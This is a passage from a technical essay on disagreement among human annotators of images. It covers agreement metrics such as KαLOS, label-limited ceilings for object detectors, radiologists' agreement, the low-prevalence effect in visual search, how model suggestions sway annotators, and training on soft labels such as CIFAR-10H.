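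These numbers probably overstate agreement. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the first stage, in which people decide what kinds of object an image contains, and that stage kept only the categories that two people had named independently. Both runs therefore started from categories that people already agreed on, so the 0.87 mostly reflects whether people find the same objects, such as chairs, once they know the image contains them.

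### KαLOS

F1 also doesn't correct for agreement by chance. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) proposes a method that does, by converting the boxes into a table that can be used to calculate Krippendorff's alpha.

One method first sets a threshold for how much two boxes must overlap to count as agreement. It compares the overlap between boxes that different people drew on the same image with the overlap between boxes from different images, which can only overlap by chance. The threshold is the overlap that is equally likely in both cases. This is an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.35 for LVIS, but only 0.004 for a set of chest X-rays, where boxes that barely touch already overlap more than one would expect by chance.

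The matching algorithm then discards pairs below the threshold, takes the best remaining pair, then the next best, and so on. It gives priority to pairs with the same name. In one LVIS picture, each annotator drew two almost identical boxes around the same animal and named one "cow" and the other "calf". Based on overlap alone, the algorithm could have matched one annotator's cow with the other's calf.

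Each group of matched boxes becomes a column in a table, and each annotator a row. If someone was supposed to annotate the image but has no box in a group, the entry is "no object". A made-up example with two annotators:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | chair | chair | cup | cup |
| Annotator B | chair | chair | cup | no object |

The last step is to compute alpha from the table, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The annotators differ on one object out of four, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. The expected disagreement is the probability that two entries drawn at random from all eight (4 chairs, 3 cups and 1 "no object") are different:

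$$D_e = 1 - \frac{4 \times 3 + 3 \times 2}{8 \times 7} \approx 0.68$$

Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.25/0.68$, or about 0.63, although the annotators agree on three objects out of four.

The "no object" rule assumes that people meant to mark everything. ReImageNet's organisers found that how much people mark depends on how hard they look, so a low alpha can come from unclear instructions as well as an inability to see what is there.

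KαLOS averages alpha over images, which penalizes disagreement heavily in images with few objects. If a scan contains one nodule and three of four radiologists mark it, alpha is 0. Chance disagreement is estimated by shuffling the answers among objects, and with only one object, shuffling changes nothing, so the observed disagreement equals the disagreement expected by chance.

This matters for the results. On pages of historical documents, where annotators mark headers, paragraphs and the like, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found an average alpha of 0.91, with 0.99 for headers and 0.45 for equations. For lung nodules in CT scans, which four radiologists had read, it was 0.37. Some of that gap must come from the averaging, since a scan usually has far fewer nodules than a page has headings and paragraphs. But the radiologists also really disagreed. Lowering the required overlap from 0.5 to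 0.2 hardly changed the score, so they must have differed mainly on whether a nodule was there and much less on its exact outline. (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst read the same result as agreement on the identity and rough location of nodules, which is hard to square with an alpha of 0.37.)

### How many annotators are enough

The datasets used in KαLOS have between two and five annotators per image, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst simulated annotators to study larger groups. Their program copies real annotations and adds errors of the kinds and sizes that people make. For example, it leaves out small objects more often than large ones because real annotators disagreed more about small objects.

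With the amount of error held constant, average agreement among simulated raters rose steeply at first as the group grew from 2 to 18, with little further gain beyond about 6 to 8. A likely reason is that extra boxes make it easier to see which ones belong to the same object. The rise doesn't mean that people would agree more in larger groups, because the simulated raters were no more accurate in large groups than in small ones.

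The figure of six to eight depends on how closely the simulated errors resemble those of real annotators. The simulated errors are mostly unrelated to what the image shows, whereas real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same blurred or half-hidden objects. When annotators share errors in this way, adding more annotators should help even less.

In another simulation, the raters belonged to two groups, each imitating one of the two real LVIS annotations. Agreement was highest with five raters from one group and one from the other. It was noticeably lower when the groups were equal or nearly equal in size, such as three from each, even if there were more raters in total. If half of the annotators think that a drawer is part of the cupboard and half don't, hiring more people who are split the same way won't resolve the disagreement, so someone has to write a rule.

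### A ceiling for object detectors

If annotators contradict one another, no model can match all of them. In a 2024 paper, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tried to calculate the highest score a model can reach on contradictory labels, which they call label convergence.

The score is mean average precision (mAP), the standard metric for object detectors. A detector gives each of its boxes a category and a confidence. For each category, the grader sorts the boxes by confidence and checks them in order, starting with the most confident. A box is correct if it overlaps enough with an annotated object that hasn't already been matched to an earlier box. At each point on the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. LVIS averages this over all categories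 and over ten overlap thresholds, from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.95. A perfect detector scores 100.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst graded people in the same way. They treated one of the two LVIS annotations as a detector's output and the other as the truth, swapping the roles at random, and gave every human box the same confidence. Over 1,000 random samples of 500 images each, people scored an average of 65.1, with a 95% interval from about 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, the best detector in their comparison, scored 66.8. They concluded that models are now capable enough for current object detection problems and are limited by the labels.

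The score of 65 is a reasonable estimate of how well one person's boxes predict another's, but a detector can score higher, partly because it can rank its boxes by confidence, which the people in this comparison could not do. Suppose 80% of someone's boxes are correct and they cover 80% of the objects. If every box has the same confidence, correct and incorrect boxes are mixed throughout the list, and average precision is about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A detector that drew the same boxes but ranked the wrong ones last would get 0.80.

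A detector can also agree with each of two annotators more than they agree with each other. If one person draws a box slightly too wide and another draws it slightly too narrow, a box halfway between overlaps more with each of them than they do with each other. Training on many people's labels pushes a model towards such compromises. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge that a model could exceed the limit by learning a convention that most annotators follow.

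The interval also describes samples of 500 images. For all 5,000, it would be roughly a third as wide, and Co-DETR would probably score above it, even though the interval is meant to be a ceiling. But the two LVIS runs shared their first stage, so independent annotators would have scored below 65.

On other datasets, detectors scored well below the estimated limit. For the historical documents, the limit was an mAP of 80 to 84, and the best model scored 50. For chest X-rays, the limit was 44 to 50, and the best model scored 31. These limits are rough, because Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst derived them from alpha with a formula fitted to other data. The formula gives an mAP of about 20 even for annotators who agree no more often than chance.

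So the LVIS result shows that small differences between good detectors mean little on that dataset, because a gain of a point or two may come from matching the annotators' habits more closely. It doesn't show that detectors perform as well as the labels allow.

### Whether an object is there at all

For hallucination, outlines matter less than whether people agree that an object is present, which annotators also have to decide when they check a model's description. Darkhalil, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark VIdeo Segmentations and Object Relations*, tested this on 186 frames from cooking videos filmed with head-mounted cameras. Each frame came with a list of objects that might be in it, 1,422 in total. Five annotators separately outlined the objects they found.

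| Annotators who outlined the object | Number of objects |
|---|---|
| All five | 940 |
| Four | 97 |
| Three | 22 |
| Two | 30 |
| One | 38 |
| None | 295 |

The annotators disagreed about 187 objects, or 13%. On 135 of them, one annotator differed from the other four, which suggests mistakes more than real ambiguity. By these counts, two random annotators would differ on about 6% of the objects, and alpha is about 0.84.

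This is good agreement, but the conditions favored it. The annotators had gone through a tutorial, a quiz and a glossary with example pictures, and they knew from the list what to look for. People who write captions or compare two descriptions of an image usually have no such list. Where all five annotators outlined an object, their outlines had an average IoU of 0.90. Some of this overlap may come from the software they shared, which snaps outlines to visible edges.

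Annotators don't always agree with themselves either. For ADE20K, another collection of scenes with outlined objects, one annotator labeled 61 images again after six months. According to *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), some objects were labeled in only one of the two versions, and others were given different names, such as a big car labeled "car" in one version and "truck" in the other.

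### Animals that look alike

Fewer adults can tell a jaguar from a leopard than can recognize a cupboard. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 15 kinds of animal in four groups of look-alikes: big cats, squirrels, hares and rabbits, and wasps and hornets. Twenty student assistants gave more than 52,000 answers for about 10,500 photographs, or roughly five each.

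The reference labels came from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife photographs. Herde and colleagues used only photographs whose identification several users had confirmed. Those users were not a formal panel of experts, so a few of the labels may be wrong. They could see where a photograph was taken, which helps a great deal in telling an American squirrel from a Eurasian one, while the students presumably had to go by the picture.

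The students were right 67% of the time, compared with about 95% for annotators of CIFAR-10H, whose ten classes are everyday things. Accuracy varied widely from student to student, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The students mostly confused animals within the same group and rarely confused animals from different groups, such as a squirrel and a rabbit.

A majority vote was right 81% of the time, so voting removed about two fifths of the errors. Herde and colleagues also built a version of the dataset that keeps one answer per photograph, choosing a wrong answer if any annotator gave one. Only 22% of the answers in this version are correct, so all the annotators were right on only 22% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been right on about 14%. The errors were therefore concentrated on certain photographs, where voting helps least.

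### Radiologists

The largest public set of chest X-rays with radiologists' markings comes from two hospitals in Vietnam. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) describes 15,000 training scans, each read by three radiologists, and 3,000 test scans, each read by five. The three readers worked independently, according to *Beyond the First Read* (2025), while the five agreed on a joint answer, so only the training scans can show disagreement. Of the training scans, 4,394 have at least one marked abnormality.

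*Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that the same three of the 17 participating radiologists read 94% of the abnormal training scans, so any measure of agreement on these scans mostly reflects those three. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's estimated limit for the dataset corresponds to an alpha of about 0.33.

Some of the team behind the dataset ran a separate test that gives more detail. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement*, had three radiologists at each hospital read 200 new scans. All six had at least ten years of experience. Any two of them agreed about 90% of the time on whether a given finding was present. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.53 at one hospital and 0.40 at the other. These are some of the findings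 at the hospital with the higher kappa:

| Finding | Average agreement of two radiologists | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Nothing abnormal | 94% | 0.88 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 92% | 0.76 |
| Nodule or mass | 91% | 0.54 |
| Pleural thickening | 86% | 0.34 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | 95% | 0.08 |
| Lung opacity | 86% | 0.07 |

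A high percentage of agreement can mean little when a condition is rarely marked. Two of the radiologists agreed about atelectasis on 98% of the scans, but their kappa was slightly below zero, which means they never marked it on the same scan. On each of the four scans where they disagreed, only one of them saw it. The perfect result for pneumothorax also deserves some caution, since the condition is rare and there may have been only a case or two among the 200 scans.

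The radiologists agreed well on whether a scan was normal but much less on what to call an abnormality. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. "Lung opacity" is a broad term for an abnormally white area, and Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst mention that VinDr-CXR's readers confused it with more specific findings such as pulmonary fibrosis. The radiologists in the test also lacked the medical histories and earlier reports that might have settled some cases in practice.

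The radiologists then read the scans again with boxes drawn by an AI system. Kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.55 at one hospital and from 0.40 to 0.42 at the other. Pham and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the 95% intervals before and after overlap almost completely, and the radiologists were also seeing the scans for the second time. Their agreement with the system rose about twice as much as their agreement with one another. They had moved towards the system's answers, which is an improvement only where those answers were right.

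### The same statement with a caption and with a photograph

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people disagree less about a scene when they can see it than when they only read about it. The study used 225 statements, each paired with a photograph and its caption. For each statement, five annotators from a pool of 21 read the caption and decided whether the statement was definitely true, definitely false or impossible to tell. The same five later judged the statement from the photograph alone. They explained every answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

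The test used statements that a photograph was likely to help people judge. In earlier datasets, all 225 statements were labelled "impossible to tell" when judged from the caption, but two thirds were labelled "true" or "false" when judged from the photograph.

Even so, disagreement was not clearly lower with photographs than with captions. The average entropy of the five answers was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, on a scale where one dissenter among five gives 0.72 and the most even split gives 1.52. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.15, so photographs may have made no difference or slightly increased disagreement, but they are unlikely to have reduced it substantially. All five people agreed on 105 statements with the caption and on 92 with the photograph.

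The averages don't show how much individual statements changed. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85. In one case, the caption read "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the statement was that a hunter is posing with his dog. With only the caption, all five people answered that they couldn't tell. With the photograph, two still couldn't tell, two answered "false" because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one answered "true" because he was clearly hunting. The photograph gave people more evidence, but they attended to different parts of it.

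Another statement was that a dog playing with a football is happy. Three people couldn't tell and two answered "true", and each person gave the same answer for the caption as for the photograph. They all seem to have seen the same thing, but the two who answered "true" assumed that a dog at play is most likely happy, while the others wanted more proof. A rule about how certain people must be to answer "definitely true" might change this, but a sharper photograph wouldn't.

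People were fairly sure of their answers even when they disagreed. With photographs, average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous statements and 4.8 on those that split three to two, so asking annotators how confident they are would miss many disputed cases. People also didn't always give the same reason for the same answer. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, and in 157 of them the same person kept the answer but changed the reason when the photograph replaced the caption.

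Riedler and colleagues chose statements that a caption leaves open, so these are not typical. People would surely agree more about simpler statements, such as "there is a dog in the picture". Five answers per statement also give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split.

In visual question answering, people answer a question about an image in their own words, so their answers can differ more. Riedler and colleagues, summarising earlier research, attribute the variation to ambiguity, subjectivity and difficulty. They cite an eye-tracking study by Hindennach, Shi and Bulling (2024), which linked disagreement to differences in where people looked. The link doesn't show which came first, since people who understand a question differently will also look in different places. Riedler and colleagues also cite Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), who found that even the best models had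 trouble reproducing the spread of people's answers. Free answers also raise the matching problem again, because "sofa" and "couch" count as a disagreement until someone decides they are the same.

### When one person disagrees with the rest

An annotator who disagrees with the others may still be right. KαLOS identifies such annotators by taking the alpha of the whole group and subtracting the alpha without that person. One annotator of the historical documents scored −0.02, so the others agreed slightly better without them. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst suggest retraining this annotator. That makes sense if the annotator had misread the guidelines, but the score would be the same if they were the only one who had read the guidelines properly.

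The 38 kitchen objects that only one annotator outlined raise the same problem, because that person may have mistaken something else for the object or may have been the only one to look closely. A single member of the five-person panel that reviewed a classifier's apparent mistakes on ImageNet could persuade the other four, but only because they talked to each other, which independent annotators don't do.

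We need evidence from outside the group to find out who is right. The majority of students was wrong on 19% of the animal photographs, and we only know this because iNaturalist's users had already identified the animals. Pham and colleagues set no correct answers for their 400 X-rays because they only wanted to measure agreement. So when one radiologist saw a collapsed lung and a colleague did not, we can't tell from their data whether the patient had one.

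## How the question, the viewing conditions and expertise change the answer

Experiments can test people's answers even when nobody knows the correct one. The researcher keeps the image the same and changes one thing about how people see it or what they have to say about it. If their answers change, the image can't have caused the change. How the answers change also matters, because some conditions add independent errors, while others produce correlated errors by pushing everyone towards the same answer.

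### Checking one label or choosing among several

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked two questions about the same 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They gathered about 14 possible labels for each picture from its official label and the top predictions of ten models. The first question copied ImageNet's procedure, in which workers only confirm a proposed class.

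For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70%, at least half as often. Some of these other labels are also correct, since many of the pictures show objects from several classes. But even when workers saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it.

For the second question, new workers saw the most popular labels (usually fewer than five) side by side. They picked one label for each object and said which object was the main one. They selected far fewer labels this way, partly because the instructions allowed only one per object. Different people could still have picked different labels for the same object, but they did so much less than one would expect from the first experiment.

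Tsipras and colleagues call the first question "somewhat leading", and it's easy to see why it invites a yes. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. Someone who has to check whether a picture shows one of them sees a small dog with a rough coat, which fits the description, and accepts it. The same dog would fit several other breeds, but the worker doesn't know that they are on the list, or which feature would tell them apart. The worker judges how well the picture $x$ fits the proposed label $A$, when the right answer depends on how well it fits all the others too:

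$$P(A|x) = \frac{P(x|A)\,P(A)}{\sum_k P(x|k)\,P(k)}$$

If five breeds fit the picture equally well and are equally common, each has a 0.2 probability of being correct. A worker who accepts all five will be wrong four times, although each answer of "yes" looked reasonable.

Many workers make this same error. ImageNet's builders kept only pictures that a convincing majority of workers had approved, but a majority would have approved many look-alikes too. Tsipras and colleagues found that workers accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as the official labels. Many of those predictions were surely right, but the finding means that a crowd checking a good model's statements one at a time may be unable to pick out the plausible mistakes.

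Choosing from a list of labels doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge, though. The workers' main label matched the official one on only about 80% of the pictures, even though the official label was among the options. Not all of the mismatches are errors. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most people picked a different main object from the one ImageNet had labeled, such as a military uniform instead of a spiked helmet.

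### Targets that rarely appear

When most proposed labels are right, "yes" is usually the correct answer, and people who check for mistakes find few. Psychologists have studied the effect of rare targets in visual search, where people say whether a display contains a target. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reduced the target's frequency from 50% to 1% of displays, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, luggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

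One might think that people simply stop seeing well when they get bored. To test this, researchers split performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well a person can tell displays with a target from displays without one. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Both come from the hit rate $H$ (the share of targets found) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of empty displays in which the person reports a target):

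$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Take a made-up observer with a $d'$ of 3 who misses 7% of targets and gives a false alarm on 6.4% of empty displays. Here $c$ is about 0. If $c$ rises to about 1 and $d'$ stays the same, the observer misses 30% of targets but gives a false alarm on only 0.7% of empty displays.

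When 1% of displays contain a target, the stricter criterion reduces the observer's total error rate from about 6.4% to 1%. That makes it sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but terrible for finding tumors, because the observer misses more of them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People applied a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity hardly changed (a difference of 0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Small studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data, so 1.8 may be too high, though the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

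Professional experience doesn't seem to protect against the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Caruso and colleagues also found no significant difference between professionals and novices across studies.

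People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of people playing a game in which they looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different from the common ones, so some may also have been harder to recognize.

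### Rare cells on an annotation platform

The experiment closest to everyday annotation is in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). People looked at pictures of single white blood cells and decided whether each was a "blast", a cancerous cell. They didn't have to search a cluttered display.

Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an older experiment in which students knew in advance what share of the cells were blasts. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the blasts on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because the average student was wrong about a blast slightly more often than right.

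They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images and compete for small prizes. Two thirds of the images were unlabeled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, and users were told after each one whether they had been right. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others.

With 20%, individual users missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts among the unlabeled images. With 50%, they missed fewer and gave more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to balanced. The unlabeled images were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the feedback users received about other cells.

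Collecting more votes helped only so much. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine users still missed 28% of the blasts. Other users gave a probability with a slider instead, and their averages missed fewer. Epping and colleagues then corrected these probabilities with a formula fitted to the feedback images:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

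Here $p$ is the probability a user gave, $f(p)$ is the corrected probability, $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the scale and $\beta$ shifts it. Correcting each user's probabilities separately made the results worse, and the averages missed about 55% of blasts. Applying a second correction, this time to the averages, reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells.

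The second correction moved the averages up or down without changing their order, so the users must already have rated most blasts above most other cells. The misses came from where the cutoff between yes and no fell, which fits the idea of a shifted criterion very well. A team can therefore correct this kind of shared error, but only if it has some images with trustworthy answers.

Misses in ordinary search tasks have other explanations. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often notice the rare target but have already pressed the button for "absent" out of habit. When people could correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and mainly attributed the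 misses to drifting attention. An undo button is easy to add, so annotation teams might as well provide one. It's unlikely to be enough for blood cells, where the DiagnosUs users had unlimited time and still missed over a third of the blasts.

### Would raters miss rare hallucinations?

Someone who checks a model's captions for hallucinations may be looking for something rare, like someone who screens luggage for weapons. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test for software that detects hallucinations, contains captions by many models. For most of these models, a high share of the sentences are correct, so it takes many sentences to collect enough mistakes.

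The low-prevalence effect would apply only if hallucinations were rare among the statements that raters see, which isn't the case if the developer picks out suspicious ones. Raters would also have to expect hallucinations to be rare. They could learn this from instructions or feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer made the shift in criterion about one standard deviation larger.

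Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories while one category became rarer. People gradually widened that category to include items they would have left out before. Similarly, a rater who rarely meets a real hallucination might start flagging harmless vagueness, such as "several people" for a picture of three. Many annotation projects do give feedback on test items, as DiagnosUs does, so the usual effect seems more likely there.

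Another difference is that a rater looks for a mismatch between a picture and a sentence, rather than for a target in a picture. The nearest laboratory task is probably deciding whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. According to Caruso and colleagues, Papesh and others found that people missed mismatches more often when they were rare, but only if they received feedback.

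Nobody seems to have tested any of this on hallucinations. A simple test would have two groups check the same false statements, one group seeing them among mostly true statements and the other among about as many true statements as false ones. Until then, it's reasonable to suspect that raters who get feedback miss many rare hallucinations, but we can't tell precisely how many from the luggage and mammogram figures.

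### Things people weren't looking for

The raters above know what kind of mistake to look for, but raters who compare two descriptions for overall quality may not be thinking about false details. People can miss even a large object when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five studies of inattentional blindness in radiology. In the best-known one, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

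Other studies in the review used unexpected objects that matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. Their results may be more relevant to diagnosis than a failure to report a gorilla in an image of a lung. In image annotation too, an expert can look directly at something and not report it because the task was about something else. Since every annotator gets the same task, many of them are likely to overlook the same thing.

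Vague targets are also harder to find than specific ones. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, describe an earlier experiment in which people looked for particular pictures (this butterfly, this shoe) and whole categories (any mammal, any piece of furniture) at once, and missed the categories more often. Raters looking for anything in a caption that the image doesn't support have an even vaguer target. Li and colleagues also mention that people who have found one target are more likely to miss a second. Psychologists disagree about whether this happens because people stop early, keep looking for something similar to the first target, or have less attention left. If the same happens with captions, raters will undercount hallucinations in captions that contain several.

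### Short looks and faint objects

Shorter viewing times make people less accurate and may also bias them. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 22 people 90 photographs for between 27 and 500 milliseconds and had them write down what they saw. People reported a good deal about objects and scenes after a single glance, but when they had little visual information, they tended to assume a scene was outdoors. Annotators normally get seconds rather than milliseconds, so these results tell us more about snap judgments than about annotators' error rates. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis of visual search, time limits did not significantly change the effect of rare targets, though tasks with short limits also tended to be easier.

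Li and colleagues used a neat method to separate random misses from repeatable ones. They showed each display to the same person twice. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of targets the person missed the first and second time, and $m_{12}$ the share missed both times. If misses are random, $m_{12}$ should equal $m_1 \times m_2$. If they depend entirely on the display, it should equal the smaller of $m_1$ and $m_2$. In between, the share of targets that the person can't find at all is

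$$d = \frac{m_{12} - m_1 m_2}{1 - m_1 - m_2 + m_{12}}$$

Suppose someone misses 20% of targets each time, and 12% both times. Chance alone would give 4%. The formula gives a $d$ of about 0.11, so this person can't find about 11% of the targets and overlooks 10% of the rest by accident.

In the first experiment, 20 students looked for a white letter T among Ls on a plain gray background, with 300 displays each shown twice. Their misses were almost entirely random. In later experiments, the letters varied in brightness and the background was noisy, a bit like a mammogram. Some misses were then random and others repeatable, with more repeatable misses for fainter targets. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) likewise found mostly random errors in simple searches (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*).

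Repeated misses seem to depend on the particular target rather than on the display as a whole. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* examined displays in which people might miss either of two targets. People missed the same target both times in 12.8% of these displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. They missed one target the first time and the other the second time in 4.9%, close to the 4% expected by chance.

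These experiments compare each person with themselves, so a repeatable miss isn't necessarily one that other people share. But if someone keeps missing a target because it is faint, others will probably miss it too. A second look or a second annotator should therefore find most objects that are plain to see, but help less with half-hidden ones. Showing people where to look may help more. People made fewer repeatable misses when software guided their attention to the location of every letter, but guidance unrelated to the letters' locations had no effect.

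### Training and expertise

Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people on ImageNet's classes and then had them classify pictures with all 1,000 classes to choose from. Only the newest models of that year matched the best of the five. The people still beat every model on object classes, so the animal classes held them back. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much of the people's accuracy came from the training.

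Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that untrained workers confused similar classes, particularly dog breeds, more than models did. Crowds may be good enough for everyday objects. Northcutt and colleagues compared non-experts with experts and concluded that non-experts can verify labels well if the interface is well designed. Their workers chose between two labels, though, which avoids most of the bias that a leading question introduces.

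A proper test of whether expertise helps people identify species would give experts and a crowd the same photographs, with reliable identifications from another source. The students who labeled look-alike animals for dopanim were not compared with experts working under the same conditions. Knowing a species is also a different skill from spotting the animal. In *Gray plumage color is more cryptic than brown in snowy landscapes*, people had 60 seconds to find a tawny owl in a photograph, and they succeeded in 88% of nearly 43,000 attempts. Birdwatching experience raised the odds of success by about 9%, which amounts to roughly one percentage point. The owl's color had a much larger effect.

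Expertise helps most when an annotator has to know which features distinguish two categories. It helps much less with noticing things, and the radiologists show that it doesn't prevent errors caused by expectations or by the way the task directs attention.

### Suggestions from a model

Annotators increasingly start from a model's answer and correct it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) tested how this affects disagreement. Eighteen volunteers marked events in videos, many of them surveillance footage, and labeled each event normal or abnormal. Each person worked on ten videos, five with a model's suggestions and five without.

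With suggestions, people took 23% less time and agreed more with each other, with average chance-corrected agreement rising from 0.62 to 0.67. They agreed more closely on when events began and ended, but the variety of labels hardly changed (entropy was 1.17 with suggestions and 1.18 without). Gutiérrez and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions mainly helped people place the boundaries, though they warn that the study is too small to rule out subtler influence.

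The entropy result is weaker than it looks because entropy was calculated from all the labels given to all parts of a video. A video with three different events therefore scores high even if everyone agrees about each one, and the score can stay the same while disagreement about any given moment falls. The record of people's edits is more informative. People changed the label of half the suggested events and accepted only 24% without any change, so they were clearly not just approving whatever was suggested. But they never deleted a suggestion. Perhaps every suggested event deserved some label, or perhaps people found it easier to rename an event than to decide that nothing worth marking had happened. The second possibility is worrying for hallucinations, because people might rename an event that never happened instead of deleting it.

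In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, where the correct answers were known. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply it made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Finding a number in a table is different from judging a photograph, but the effect of extra effort probably carries over, so raters who have to explain every hallucination they flag will likely flag fewer.

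*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions also swayed crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous text task. The evidence for photographs and captions is weaker. ReImageNet, for example, had no comparison group that worked without suggestions.

People also differ in how readily they follow a suggestion. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Skeptics caught more of the wrong figures than people who liked automation. A team that mostly recruits enthusiasts could have annotators who agree well with one another because they all accept the model's suggestions.

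## Training on the spread of human answers instead of one label

A majority vote turns several people's answers into one label, called a hard label, and discards the other answers. If seven out of ten people say a picture shows a cat and three say a dog, the dataset records "cat", as it would if all ten had agreed. A developer who keeps the votes can train on a soft label instead, which here gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3.

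Both kinds of label fit the usual training procedure for classifiers, which minimizes the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the label's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's. Two possible predictions for this picture have the following losses:

| Predicted probability of cat | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
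| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The more confident prediction has the lower loss with the hard label, and 0.999 would lower it further, but the less confident prediction does better with the soft label. Almost all of the first prediction's soft-label loss of 1.39 comes from the three people who said "dog", because the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.01. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, the entropy of the votes (using natural logarithms). The loss above that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the votes. It is 0.78 for the first prediction and 0 for the second.

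A developer can get the same effect with hard labels if the training program uses the answer of one randomly chosen annotator out of the ten each time it shows the model the picture. The label will be "cat" 70% of the time, and the average loss will be the same as with the soft label. A dataset that keeps every annotator's answer as a separate example therefore preserves the disagreement that a majority vote would remove.

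### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of soft labels for images in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They chose it partly because people disagree more about blurry pictures.

Peterson and colleagues had 2,571 workers on Mechanical Turk label the 10,000 test images. Each worker practiced first and then sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, whose positions varied between workers. The researchers set no time limit but asked workers to be both fast and accurate. They checked attention with an obvious image every 20 images and excluded 14 workers who got too many of these wrong. That left 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. Roughly 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

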